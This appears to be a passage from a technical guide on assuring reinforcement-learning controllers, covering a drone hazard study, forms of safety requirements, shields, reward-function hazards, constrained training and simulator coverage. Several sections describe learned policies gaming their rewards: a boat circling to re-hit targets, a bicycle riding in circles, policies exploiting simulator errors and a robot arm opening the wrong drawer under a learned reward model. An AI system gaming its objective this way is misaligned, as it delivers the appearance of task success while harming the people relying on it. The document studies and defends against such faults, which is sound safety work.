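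Developers use the results to limit where the policy may operate and to change its training, for example by altering the reward function or adding a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder training conditions. They then repeat the analysis on each new policy until the remaining loss scenarios are acceptable.

### The drone study

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated quadrotor, based on the small Crazyflie 2.0, that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. They trained the policy for 20 million timesteps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but published results only for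 obstacle avoidance. In that test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and must reach a point on the other side.

| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 ("medium") | 55% |
| One tree | 18 ("heavy") | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) presented an earlier version of these results in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides from September 2025. The success rates in the slides were 100% for the baseline, 90% for a new type of obstacle and 55% for "heavy wind". In the paper, 55% is the rate for medium wind, and the rate for heavy wind is 40%. The slides also describe the baseline as keeping the minimum separation, but according to the paper, the drone violated it in the baseline too, although every flight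 reached the far side.

That second difference matters more, because the 0.25-metre separation is the study's own safety constraint. The policy breaks it even in still air with a single tree, so it does not meet the constraint at any wind speed. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Even without the breaches, the success rates would be weak evidence for this, because each condition was tested with only 20 flights. At 95% confidence, 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and 19 successes with one of up to 22%.

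The drop to 55% in medium wind is too large to be chance, but the effect of the three trees is less certain. If the obstacle made no difference, two failures in 40 flights would both occur in the three-tree group about a quarter of the time. Some of the failures in heavy wind may also have little to do with the policy, because no policy could make headway against an 18-metre wind if the 15-metre limit applies to speed through the air.

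To fix this, the team added training stages with increasing wind, at 3 million timesteps per wind level, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper omits the results for lack of space, but the 2025 slides report that the success rate rose from 55% to 95% after the team added wind to the training. If each figure comes from 20 flights, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so retraining probably helped. But neither document reports whether the new policy keeps its distance from trees, which the old one failed to do even without wind.

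RL-STPA also depends heavily on how the analysts divide the mission, which they do by hand. If every obstacle test starts from the same distance, the tests leave out the handover between phases, when the drone may arrive at an untested speed or angle. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation tests can miss rare failures, that they reveal correlations more readily than causes, and that a simulator may lack real-world hazards. A team can use RL-STPA in a safety case to show that it searched for hazards systematically, but not that it found them all.

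### One hazard, four requirements

A team can turn the hazard "the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle" into several different requirements. Let $d$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle and $B$ the number of timesteps in a mission when $d$ is below 0.25 metres. The numerical limits below are illustrative.

| Form | Requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per mission | $B = 0$ in every mission | A proof, or a safeguard that rules out breaches |
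| Probability per mission | $P(B \ge 1) \le 0.01$ | The share of test missions with a breach |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[B] \le 2$ | The average of $B$ and how much it varies |
| Temporal logic | Every breach ends within half a second | A time-stamped record of $d$ for each mission |

Tests can show that a controller breaks the limit per mission, but they cannot prove that it never will, because the next mission may be the first with a breach. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that a limit on a mission's total is equivalent to a limit at each step on the remaining allowance. When the limit is above zero, as with the delivery vehicle's 20 timesteps, the policy should therefore receive the remaining allowance as an input. The vehicle's policy did not receive this input.

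To estimate the probability, the tester only has to count missions. If 299 independent missions pass without a breach, the team can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below 1%. One breach raises the number needed to 473. As with the vehicle's success rate, the requirement also has to specify which missions it covers.

A limit on the mean is the easiest form to train for but the weakest safety claim because, as with the delivery vehicle, an acceptable average can include missions with long breaches. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under a strict limit of 5, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage every time. If only the mean is limited to 5, the best policy moves left at random with probability 5/6 at each step, so the damage exceeds 5 in about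 a third of runs ($(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$).

A strict enough limit on the mean does guarantee the probability, because a mission with a breach adds at least 1 to the count:

$$P(B \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[B]$$

Keeping the mean below 0.01 therefore keeps the share of missions with a breach below 1%. But a policy can meet the 1% limit with a higher mean. For example, one that breaches in 0.5% of missions, for 100 timesteps each time, has a mean of 0.5.

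Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this relation in training. Learning tended to stall when they constrained the probability directly, possibly because the signal from whole missions is so sparse. They therefore constrained a smoothed, discounted cost. Discounting weakens the guarantee by a factor that grows with the length of the mission. Over 1,000 timesteps, which is ten seconds in their drone simulation, a 1% limit guarantees only 1.05% under their formula when $\gamma = 0.9999$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is about 2,300, so the limit guarantees nothing unless the developers tighten it. Policies trained with this method ran on a real humanoid robot and flew a real Crazyflie drone around obstacles, though Mestres and colleagues note that the experiments did not meet some assumptions of their theory.

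Temporal logic can express the order and duration of events, which a count cannot. In signal temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", each within a stated interval. The requirement in the last row of the table, with time in seconds, is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\left(d < 0.25 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,0.5]}\,(d \ge 0.25)\right)$$

At 100 timesteps per second, a single one-second breach and 100 separate breaches of a hundredth of a second each both give $B = 100$, but only the one-second breach violates this requirement. The short breaches may or may not be acceptable, depending on what the drone is flying past, so a team may want to limit the number of breaches as well. The formula applies to one mission at a time, so the team also has to decide whether every mission must satisfy it or only a certain share.

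A program can check such a formula on each recorded flight and calculate a margin, positive if the flight passes and negative if it fails. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) required a simulated F-16 to hold its airspeed within 5% of the target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. At a target of 500 feet per second, a run whose worst error in that window is 3 feet per second has a margin of $0.05 - 0.006 = 0.044$. Errors in the first 50 seconds don't affect the margin, however large they are, so choosing the interval is a safety decision.

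Their results also show why a team should not average the margins. In the hardest scenario, two shielded versions of the controller had the same mean margin, 0.017, but one met the requirement in 75% of runs and the other in 95%. Without a shield, the policy met the requirement in every nominal run but in only 60% of the hardest ones. Beirami and Islam also narrowed the permitted band from 5% to 2%, so that drop is not due to disturbances alone.

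### When the policy has only partial authority

All four forms describe the whole machine, so if the policy shares control, engineers have to work out what each controller must contribute. In the drone simulation of Mestres and colleagues, the policy outputs velocity commands and a conventional controller carries them out. If that controller could stray up to 0.1 metres from the commanded path, the policy would have to plan for 0.35 metres of clearance to keep the drone 0.25 metres from obstacles. Engineers would then need evidence for both the 0.1-metre tracking error and the 0.35-metre planned clearance.

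The division is more complicated when another component can override the policy. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a learned autopilot brings an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. A filter changes any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test area. A separate monitor checks limits such as angle of attack and can hand control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time. Mission phases alone would not show who or what can override the autopilot, so a team using RL-STPA on such a system would also need STPA's control diagram.

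The separation requirement now applies mainly to the filter, which must correct unsafe commands but act only when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers should set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms. Softer requirements, such as staying out of the leading aircraft's jet wash, still apply to the policy. They influence its training, but the filter does not enforce them. Crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless, but lingering in it can lead to loss of control, so a time limit would suit this hazard better than a ban.

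The team still needs to analyse the policy when there is a filter. Leveson and Thomas keep unsafe actions on the list even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or be insufficient. Suppose the aircraft may break separation in at most one mission in 10,000, and the filter misses one dangerous command in 100. Assuming no more than one dangerous command per mission, the policy may then give such a command in at most about one mission in 100. The team must also measure the filter's miss rate in the situations that this policy creates, so it would have to repeat the measurement after retraining.

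The policy and the filter may also fail together. In the control diagram of Hobbs and colleagues, the policy, the filter and the monitor all receive the same position reports from the airframe. A wrong position could cause the policy to steer towards the other aircraft and the filter to accept that command as safe. The safety pilot receives the same reports but can also look out of the window. One of the policy's soft requirements is to fly no higher than the leading aircraft, so that the pilot can keep that aircraft in sight.

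## Checking the reward function as a source of hazards

A safety requirement affects a policy only if developers build it into training, usually through the reward function. The delivery vehicle's reward includes neither the 20-timestep limit nor the 10% limit on collisions. A safety team therefore has good reason to search the reward function for hazards, and can do much of this using only arithmetic on a few hypothetical runs.

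### How a reasonable reward leads to unsafe behaviour

Designers sometimes leave a harm out of the reward. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that crosses stepping stones. A bonus for reaching the last stone encouraged the controller to put each foot down quickly, and without a separate term the reward would not penalize hard landings. The designers added a term that reduces the foot's speed at touchdown.

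A bonus for progress can give a controller more reward for repeating part of a journey than for finishing it. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. As Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A policy can also exploit simulator errors. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the absolute value of the work done by a robot's joints, because otherwise the policy could gain reward from inaccuracies in the simulated contacts.

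Whether a reward function has a loophole often depends on the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Rewarding the targets would have done little harm if they had not reappeared, so designers have to analyse a reward together with its environment.

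Discounting gives less weight to harms that come later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers near them while its battery drains dangerously. Suppose it earns 1 point per timestep of hovering and nothing for flying home, home is 300 timesteps away, and a crash loses it 1,000 points. If the drone has just enough charge left to fly home but hovers until the battery is empty, it earns 300 points and then loses 1,000. Without discounting, flying home scores higher. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 300 points shrink to 95 and the crash penalty to 49, so hovering until it crashes scores 46 points more than flying home.

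The rules for ending an episode can make failing early score better than continuing, because no further penalties follow. In *Load-Aware Quadruped Navigation with Online Contact-based Geometry Estimation* (2026), a four-legged robot loses 0.5 points per timestep. It earns 400 points for reaching the goal, but loses 10 if its body hits something, 40 if it runs out of time and 50 if it gets stuck. All four events end the episode. If the robot has no chance of reaching the goal, it loses the fewest points by hitting something immediately. If it would otherwise walk for another 200 timesteps and then either arrive or run out of time, walking on scores better on average only if its chance of arriving exceeds about 30%. This calculation omits the other per-step terms, including rewards for speed and heading that favour walking on.

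A time limit can also create a hazard. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a legged robot for its position only at the end of the episode. Unless the designers prevent it, the policy learns to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulator then resets the robot, but a real robot would crash.

Designers can address badly chosen episode endings in several ways. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives a walking robot a constant bonus for every timestep it survives, although a robot can collect this bonus by standing still. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops a simulated car where it crashed and leaves it in the episode. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot that tilts more than 63 degrees has a 1% chance per timestep of ending the episode, which gives it about 100 timesteps to practise recovering.

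### The price of a collision

Even a reward that includes every harm can weigh them wrongly. The delivery vehicle loses 0.1 points per timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision. Suppose it can cross a zone for 20 timesteps or take a detour with a higher risk of hitting the obstacle. The two options carry the same expected penalty when

$$20 \times 0.1 = \Delta p \times 10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta p = 0.2$$

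Spending 20 timesteps in a zone therefore carries the same penalty as a rise of 20 percentage points in the probability of a collision. If the detour raises that probability by 15 points, it scores better, even though this rise alone exceeds the 10% limit on collisions.

The calculation ignores discounting and the progress the vehicle loses when a collision ends its mission. If the lost progress is worth 5 points, a collision lowers the return by 15 points in total, and the break-even rise drops to 13 percentage points. Discounting increases it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 timesteps ahead counts for 3.7 points and a zone crossing that starts now counts for 1.8, so the break-even rise is about 50 percentage points. Adjusting the two penalties can't reproduce the 20-timestep limit, because the 21st timestep in a zone carries the same 0.1-point penalty as the first.

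In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a way to compare the trade-offs in a reward function with human judgement. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare how the reward function scored a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher.

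Their second test finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed and every other trip ends in a crash halfway, the two are equal when

$$p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{parked})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for the trip. Knox and colleagues convert $p$ to a distance per collision by multiplying the length of a trip by $p/(1-p) + 0.5$. The 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before each crash.

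For example, suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip, half of them by the midpoint, and loses 200 for a collision. A crash halfway then scores $50 - 200 = -150$, and staying parked scores 0. Driving has the same expected score as staying parked when the car completes the trip with probability $p = 0.6$, which works out to one collision every 20 kilometres. The designers would have to raise the penalty from 200 points to 10 million to move this break-even rate to one collision every million kilometres.

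Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would outscore parking at a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

The same calculation applies to newer reward functions. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for a collision and can drive on afterwards. A trip that reaches the goal after one collision therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 for staying parked. Nobody gets hurt in simulation, but a team that reused these reward weights for a real car would also adopt this trade-off between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

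Raising the penalty for a collision can stop the policy from learning the task. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trained simulated cars to merge and to turn across traffic, with a penalty of 50 for a collision and no reward or penalty for failing to complete the manoeuvre. A success after five seconds earned about 28 points, so trying was worthwhile as long as fewer than 36% of attempts ended in a collision. A penalty of 1,000 lowered this break-even rate to about 3%, and the policies often did not attempt the manoeuvre. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves.

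### Adding hints without changing the task

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long trip gives the algorithm little to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for behaviour that usually helps, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising lane changes. But a penalty on lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these shaped rewards in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from the task itself. More recently, Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, rewarded simulated cars for keeping near the centre of the road and for moving at 2.5 metres per second or more.

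Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

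$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every state where an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy has no influence on the starting state. The shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without more knowledge of the MDP, a designer cannot guarantee that any other kind of added bonus will preserve the best policy. Wiewiora later showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial value estimates.

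Klassen illustrates the theorem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 3 extra for each step in the right direction. Going one step forward and one step back earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, so the bicycle can earn points forever without arriving. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back cancels the 3 extra points and the round trip loses 2 points.

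It is easy to overlook the rule that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. If the potential rises towards the goal and is not set to zero after a crash, a policy that crashes near the goal keeps most of the bonus for getting there. Setting the potential to zero removes that bonus at the last step.

A team can use the theorem in an assurance argument to support the claim that its shaping does not change how the reward ranks policies. The evidence would be the formula for the potential, a check that the shaping uses the same $\gamma$ as training, and a test that the potential is zero at every kind of episode ending. The theorem does not show that the task reward itself is right. In the delivery vehicle's published formula, the task reward consists entirely of rewards for progress. Without discounting, they add up to $\beta$ times the net reduction in distance, so driving in circles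 earns nothing. But a vehicle that stops just short of the goal earns almost as much as one that arrives. Imrie and colleagues do not say whether any of the missions that ran out of energy ended this way.

### When optimising a proxy cannot backfire

A designer might hope to prove that a reward can't be hacked at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which captures everything people care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

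$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), and the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one choice of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which earns a higher true reward.

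This robot has only eight possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike. If the set instead contains every policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two different sets of weights will rank some pair of policies differently, however similar the policies are. The same limit applies even among policies with near-optimal proxy scores.

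A neural-network policy can vary continuously, so a safety case should not rest on the claim that raising the reward can never reduce safety. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating policies before deployment. Developers who have trained ten candidate policies can check all 45 pairs for cases where the policy with the higher return also had more safety violations. Any such pair would be evidence of a fault in the reward, but finding none among ten policies would be only weak evidence about the next policy.

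The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward can be hackable even if training never reaches the harmful policies. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than an existing base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition of this kind to prove, under its assumptions, that a repaired reward is not hackable. A team can also make the comparison directly by testing the new controller and the existing one against the same safety requirements.

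### Constrained MDPs and the single run

A constrained MDP keeps safety costs separate from the reward. The learning problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $c$ is the cost of a step and $d$ is the limit. The usual training method combines the two in a Lagrangian:

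$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The algorithm improves the policy on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, measures the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ and then adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. If each collision counts as 1, the limit is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 20, a measured collision rate of 15% raises $\lambda$ by 1. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for a collision. Training now finds this penalty, and the safety team supplies the limit, which it can take from a requirement. The multiplier may still be changing when training stops, so the team has to measure the collision rate again on the frozen policy.

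Like any limit on a mean, the constraint allows some very unsafe missions if the rest are safe enough. Suppose each timestep in an unsafe zone has a cost of 1, the limit is 20 and there is no discounting. A vehicle that avoids the zones in 92% of missions and spends all 250 timesteps in them in the other 8% has an expected cost of $0.08 \times 250 = 20$. It satisfies the constraint, and $\lambda$ does not change because its update uses only the average.

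The constrained baselines in *SafeExplorer* (2026) limit how often simulated robots fall by assigning each fall a cost of 1 and setting a cost limit of 0.05. Since a fall ends the run, a limit on the undiscounted cost would allow falls in at most 5% of runs. But the training settings discount costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a fall at timestep 300 counts for only 0.049. If the limit applied to the discounted cost, a policy that fell at timestep 300 in every run would satisfy it. A reviewer should check whether the training software compares the discounted or undiscounted total with the limit.

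In *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-critical Applications*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) consider optimising the worst possible run instead. This guarantees a minimum return but typically sacrifices a lot of performance to avoid very unlikely outcomes. They propose checking safety constraints on a simplified model and then restricting the learner to actions that the checked plan allows. The safety guarantee depends on the simplified model being accurate.

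### A review procedure for rewards

Knox and colleagues turned their analysis into eight sanity checks. The review below is based on those checks and the formal results above. The safety team can complete most of it before the main training run.

| Check | What the team does | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Match every hazard to a reward term, a constraint or a safeguard outside the policy | Table of hazards, with a reason for every gap |
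| Ranking | Score invented runs, such as staying parked, crashing halfway and driving in circles | Scores beside the order that engineers and operators agreed beforehand |
| Prices | Calculate break-even rates between harms, and between acting and doing nothing | Break-even rates beside the limits in the requirements |
| Timing | Repeat the ranking and price checks with the training discount and every kind of ending | Scores for early, late and deliberate failures |
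| Shaping | Separate hints from the task reward and check the form of each hint | Potential formula and test results for endings |
| Training | Log each safety requirement separately from the reward | Curves of both, and recordings of the highest-scoring runs |

The team should score the invented runs with the code that training will use. This would immediately expose a sign error like the one in the delivery vehicle's published formula. Reviewers also need the discount factor, the rules for ending episodes and the length of a timestep. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications in detail, and only one thoroughly described the reward and all of these.

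The team has to repeat the review whenever the reward changes, which may be often. In all eight cases where researchers described their design process to Knox and colleagues, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. A reward tuned this way may suit only one learning algorithm or one length of training. AMLAS-RL already requires developers to log the reward function. They could add to that log every earlier version, the behaviour that prompted each change and the new scores for the invented runs.

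### Detecting faults in learned rewards

Some robotics teams now use a reward model, a neural network that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction, which leaves reviewers with no formula to check. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that had to open the middle of several drawers. Training with a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. On a real arm, with 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after it, and 10.0% after training with a reward based on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete.

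The reward model gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. Most failures scored low because the arm achieved very little, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of training that applies a penalty of strength $\beta$ when the policy moves away from its initial version. The best policy multiplies each run's initial probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the run's score. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the runs it can replace.

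Developers can use this as a check before training. They run the initial policy, label each run by outcome, score it with the reward model and flag any harmful outcome that scores above the runs it competes with. The check's prediction was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training once took 5,040. Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward by moving every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position in the simulator and scoring the new images. With the repaired reward, wrong-drawer failures on the real arm fell to 10.8%, and the success rate stayed about the same.

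A team could apply the same check to a hand-written reward by comparing the average return of missions that end in a collision with the average for all missions. The check works only if someone has anticipated and labelled the harmful outcome and the initial policy already produces it occasionally. It therefore suits fine-tuning a working policy better than training from scratch.

Other methods look for reward hacking during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) tested automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. The detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so about one alarm in five was false and about 18% of the hacking was missed. That is good enough for choosing which runs an engineer should watch, but a lack of alarms would be weak evidence that the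 reward function is sound.

If a robot learns its reward from human demonstrations, the demonstrations may reveal what is missing from it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that people keep a feature of the task nearly constant when they are deliberately controlling it. If a feature varies widely, the demonstrations may not have specified it, so their method requests more demonstrations aimed at that feature. These recovered the intended reward significantly better than randomly requested ones did. A feature can also vary widely because it does not matter, so the people giving the demonstrations would need to be asked which is the case.

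## Arguing that the training environment covers the operating domain

Even with a sound reward function, a policy learns only from the conditions it encounters in training. For supervised models, AMLAS addresses this with the claim that the development data are sufficient. For a learned controller, the developers have to support two claims instead: that the training environment can generate the conditions in which they intend the system to work (the operating domain), and that the policy encountered those conditions during training.

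### Conditions that could occur and conditions that did

A training environment can lack a condition entirely, as when Senczyszyn and colleagues first trained their forest drone without wind. It can also include a condition too rarely for the controller to learn from it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy task in which an agent falls through a map and has to steer around obstacles. The agent starts in an easy region in 90% of episodes, in a region where no policy can survive in 9.99%, and in a difficult but survivable region in 0.01%. The environment can generate the difficult starts, but a training run of 500 episodes has a 95% chance of containing none.

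Assessors can examine the environment before training begins. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose that applicants list every variable, uncertainty and disturbance in service, and compare the range of states there with the range in the training environment. Assessors can check what the policy encountered only after training, using a log of each episode's conditions and the states the policy reached. The framework of Dearstyne and colleagues includes three questions for developers about the diversity and coverage of their scenarios, but it specifies no measure of coverage.

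### Why retraining changes the evidence

The state-visitation distribution describes how often a policy finds itself in each state. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the usual discounted form:

$$d^{\pi}(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(s_t = s' \mid s_0)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1. For a continuous state, $s'$ stands for a region, such as "within 2 metres of the mast". Discounting is less suitable for an assurance argument than for the mathematics of learning, because it gives little weight to the later parts of a flight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last 100 steps of a 500-step flight get only about 1% of the weight, although they make up a fifth of the flight and include the landing. A safety team should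 therefore count timesteps without discounting.

The formula includes the policy $\pi$ but not the reward, which affects the distribution indirectly by determining which policy training produces. Suppose a drone passes a mast through a narrow gap in half of its episodes and over open ground in the other half. The developers double the penalty for close passes and retrain, and the new policy uses the gap in 1% of episodes. Over 500 episodes, the number of flights through the gap falls from 250 to 5, although the simulator and the training plan are unchanged. If something later blocks the open route, the drone has to fly a manoeuvre that was rare in the new policy's training.

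The simulator draws the wind speed, payload and starting position before the policy acts, so the policy does not affect them as it affects the states reached during flight. If the team retrains on the same schedule, it can expect the same coverage of these scenario parameters, but it has to log the states reached during flight again.

Theorists compare two policies by the largest ratio between their state-visitation distributions, one form of what they call a distribution mismatch coefficient:

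$$C = \max_{s} \frac{d^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s)}{d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s)}$$

If $C$ is 20 and the old policy spent 0.1% of its time in states where the simulator is unreliable, the new policy spends at most 2% of its time there. If the new policy enters a region that the old one never visited, $C$ is infinite and the old log gives no such bound. How much policies can differ also depends on the task. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures this by taking the highest probability with which any policy reaches each state and action, then adding up these probabilities. The total is low when different policies mostly visit the same states, as they would in a narrow tunnel, and high when they can visit very different ones. Nobody could calculate it exactly for a real drone, but a team that gives its policy more freedom should expect each retraining to make more of the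 old log obsolete.

### One checkable requirement for each data property

Imrie and colleagues apply the four AMLAS data properties to a simulator and a training plan only in general terms. The requirements below show how a team might make those properties checkable for a drone that lands on rooftops. The numbers are illustrative.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Simulated altimeter noise and delay lie within the range measured on the real drone | Bench measurements beside the simulator's settings |
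| Accuracy | Given the motor commands from a real flight, the simulator predicts the position one second later to within 10 centimetres in 95% of cases | Replays of flights that nobody used to tune the simulator |
| Balance | At least 20% of training episodes have wind of 8 to 10 metres per second | Log of the wind in each episode |
| Completeness | Every pair of scenario-parameter levels occurs in at least one training episode | Table of pairs, with a count for each |

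For balance, a team can also compare whole distributions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, do this one parameter at a time with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ is the distribution in the data. The divergence is zero if they match. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They assign a probability of one in a million to any empty bin, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite.

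These thresholds are too lenient for rare hazards. If 1% of real landings take place in strong gusts and the training data contain no gusts, the divergence is about 0.08, which counts as good. Stefani and colleagues then check completeness separately, which would catch the gap. Checking parameters one at a time also can't show which values occur together. Payload and wind speed could each have the right distribution even if no episode combines a heavy payload with strong wind.

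Training data need not match the operating distribution. The balance requirement in the table sets strong wind at 20% of episodes, and the team might choose that figure even if only 5% of real landings are that windy, because the policy needs more training in those conditions. Trials that estimate the failure rate in service, however, must match the real mix of conditions, or the team must reweight the results. The training plan should therefore give its own target mix and the reason for it.

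### Simulator errors that training exploits

A simulator that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate for the actions a policy learns, because training favours any action that earns reward in simulation, including actions that work only there. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) describes a policy trained to swing a hanging pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. The policy succeeded in simulation, but on the real cart it changed the motor voltage by more than 15 volts within 0.02 seconds. The plastic wheel slipped and broke, and the experiment ended after about two seconds.

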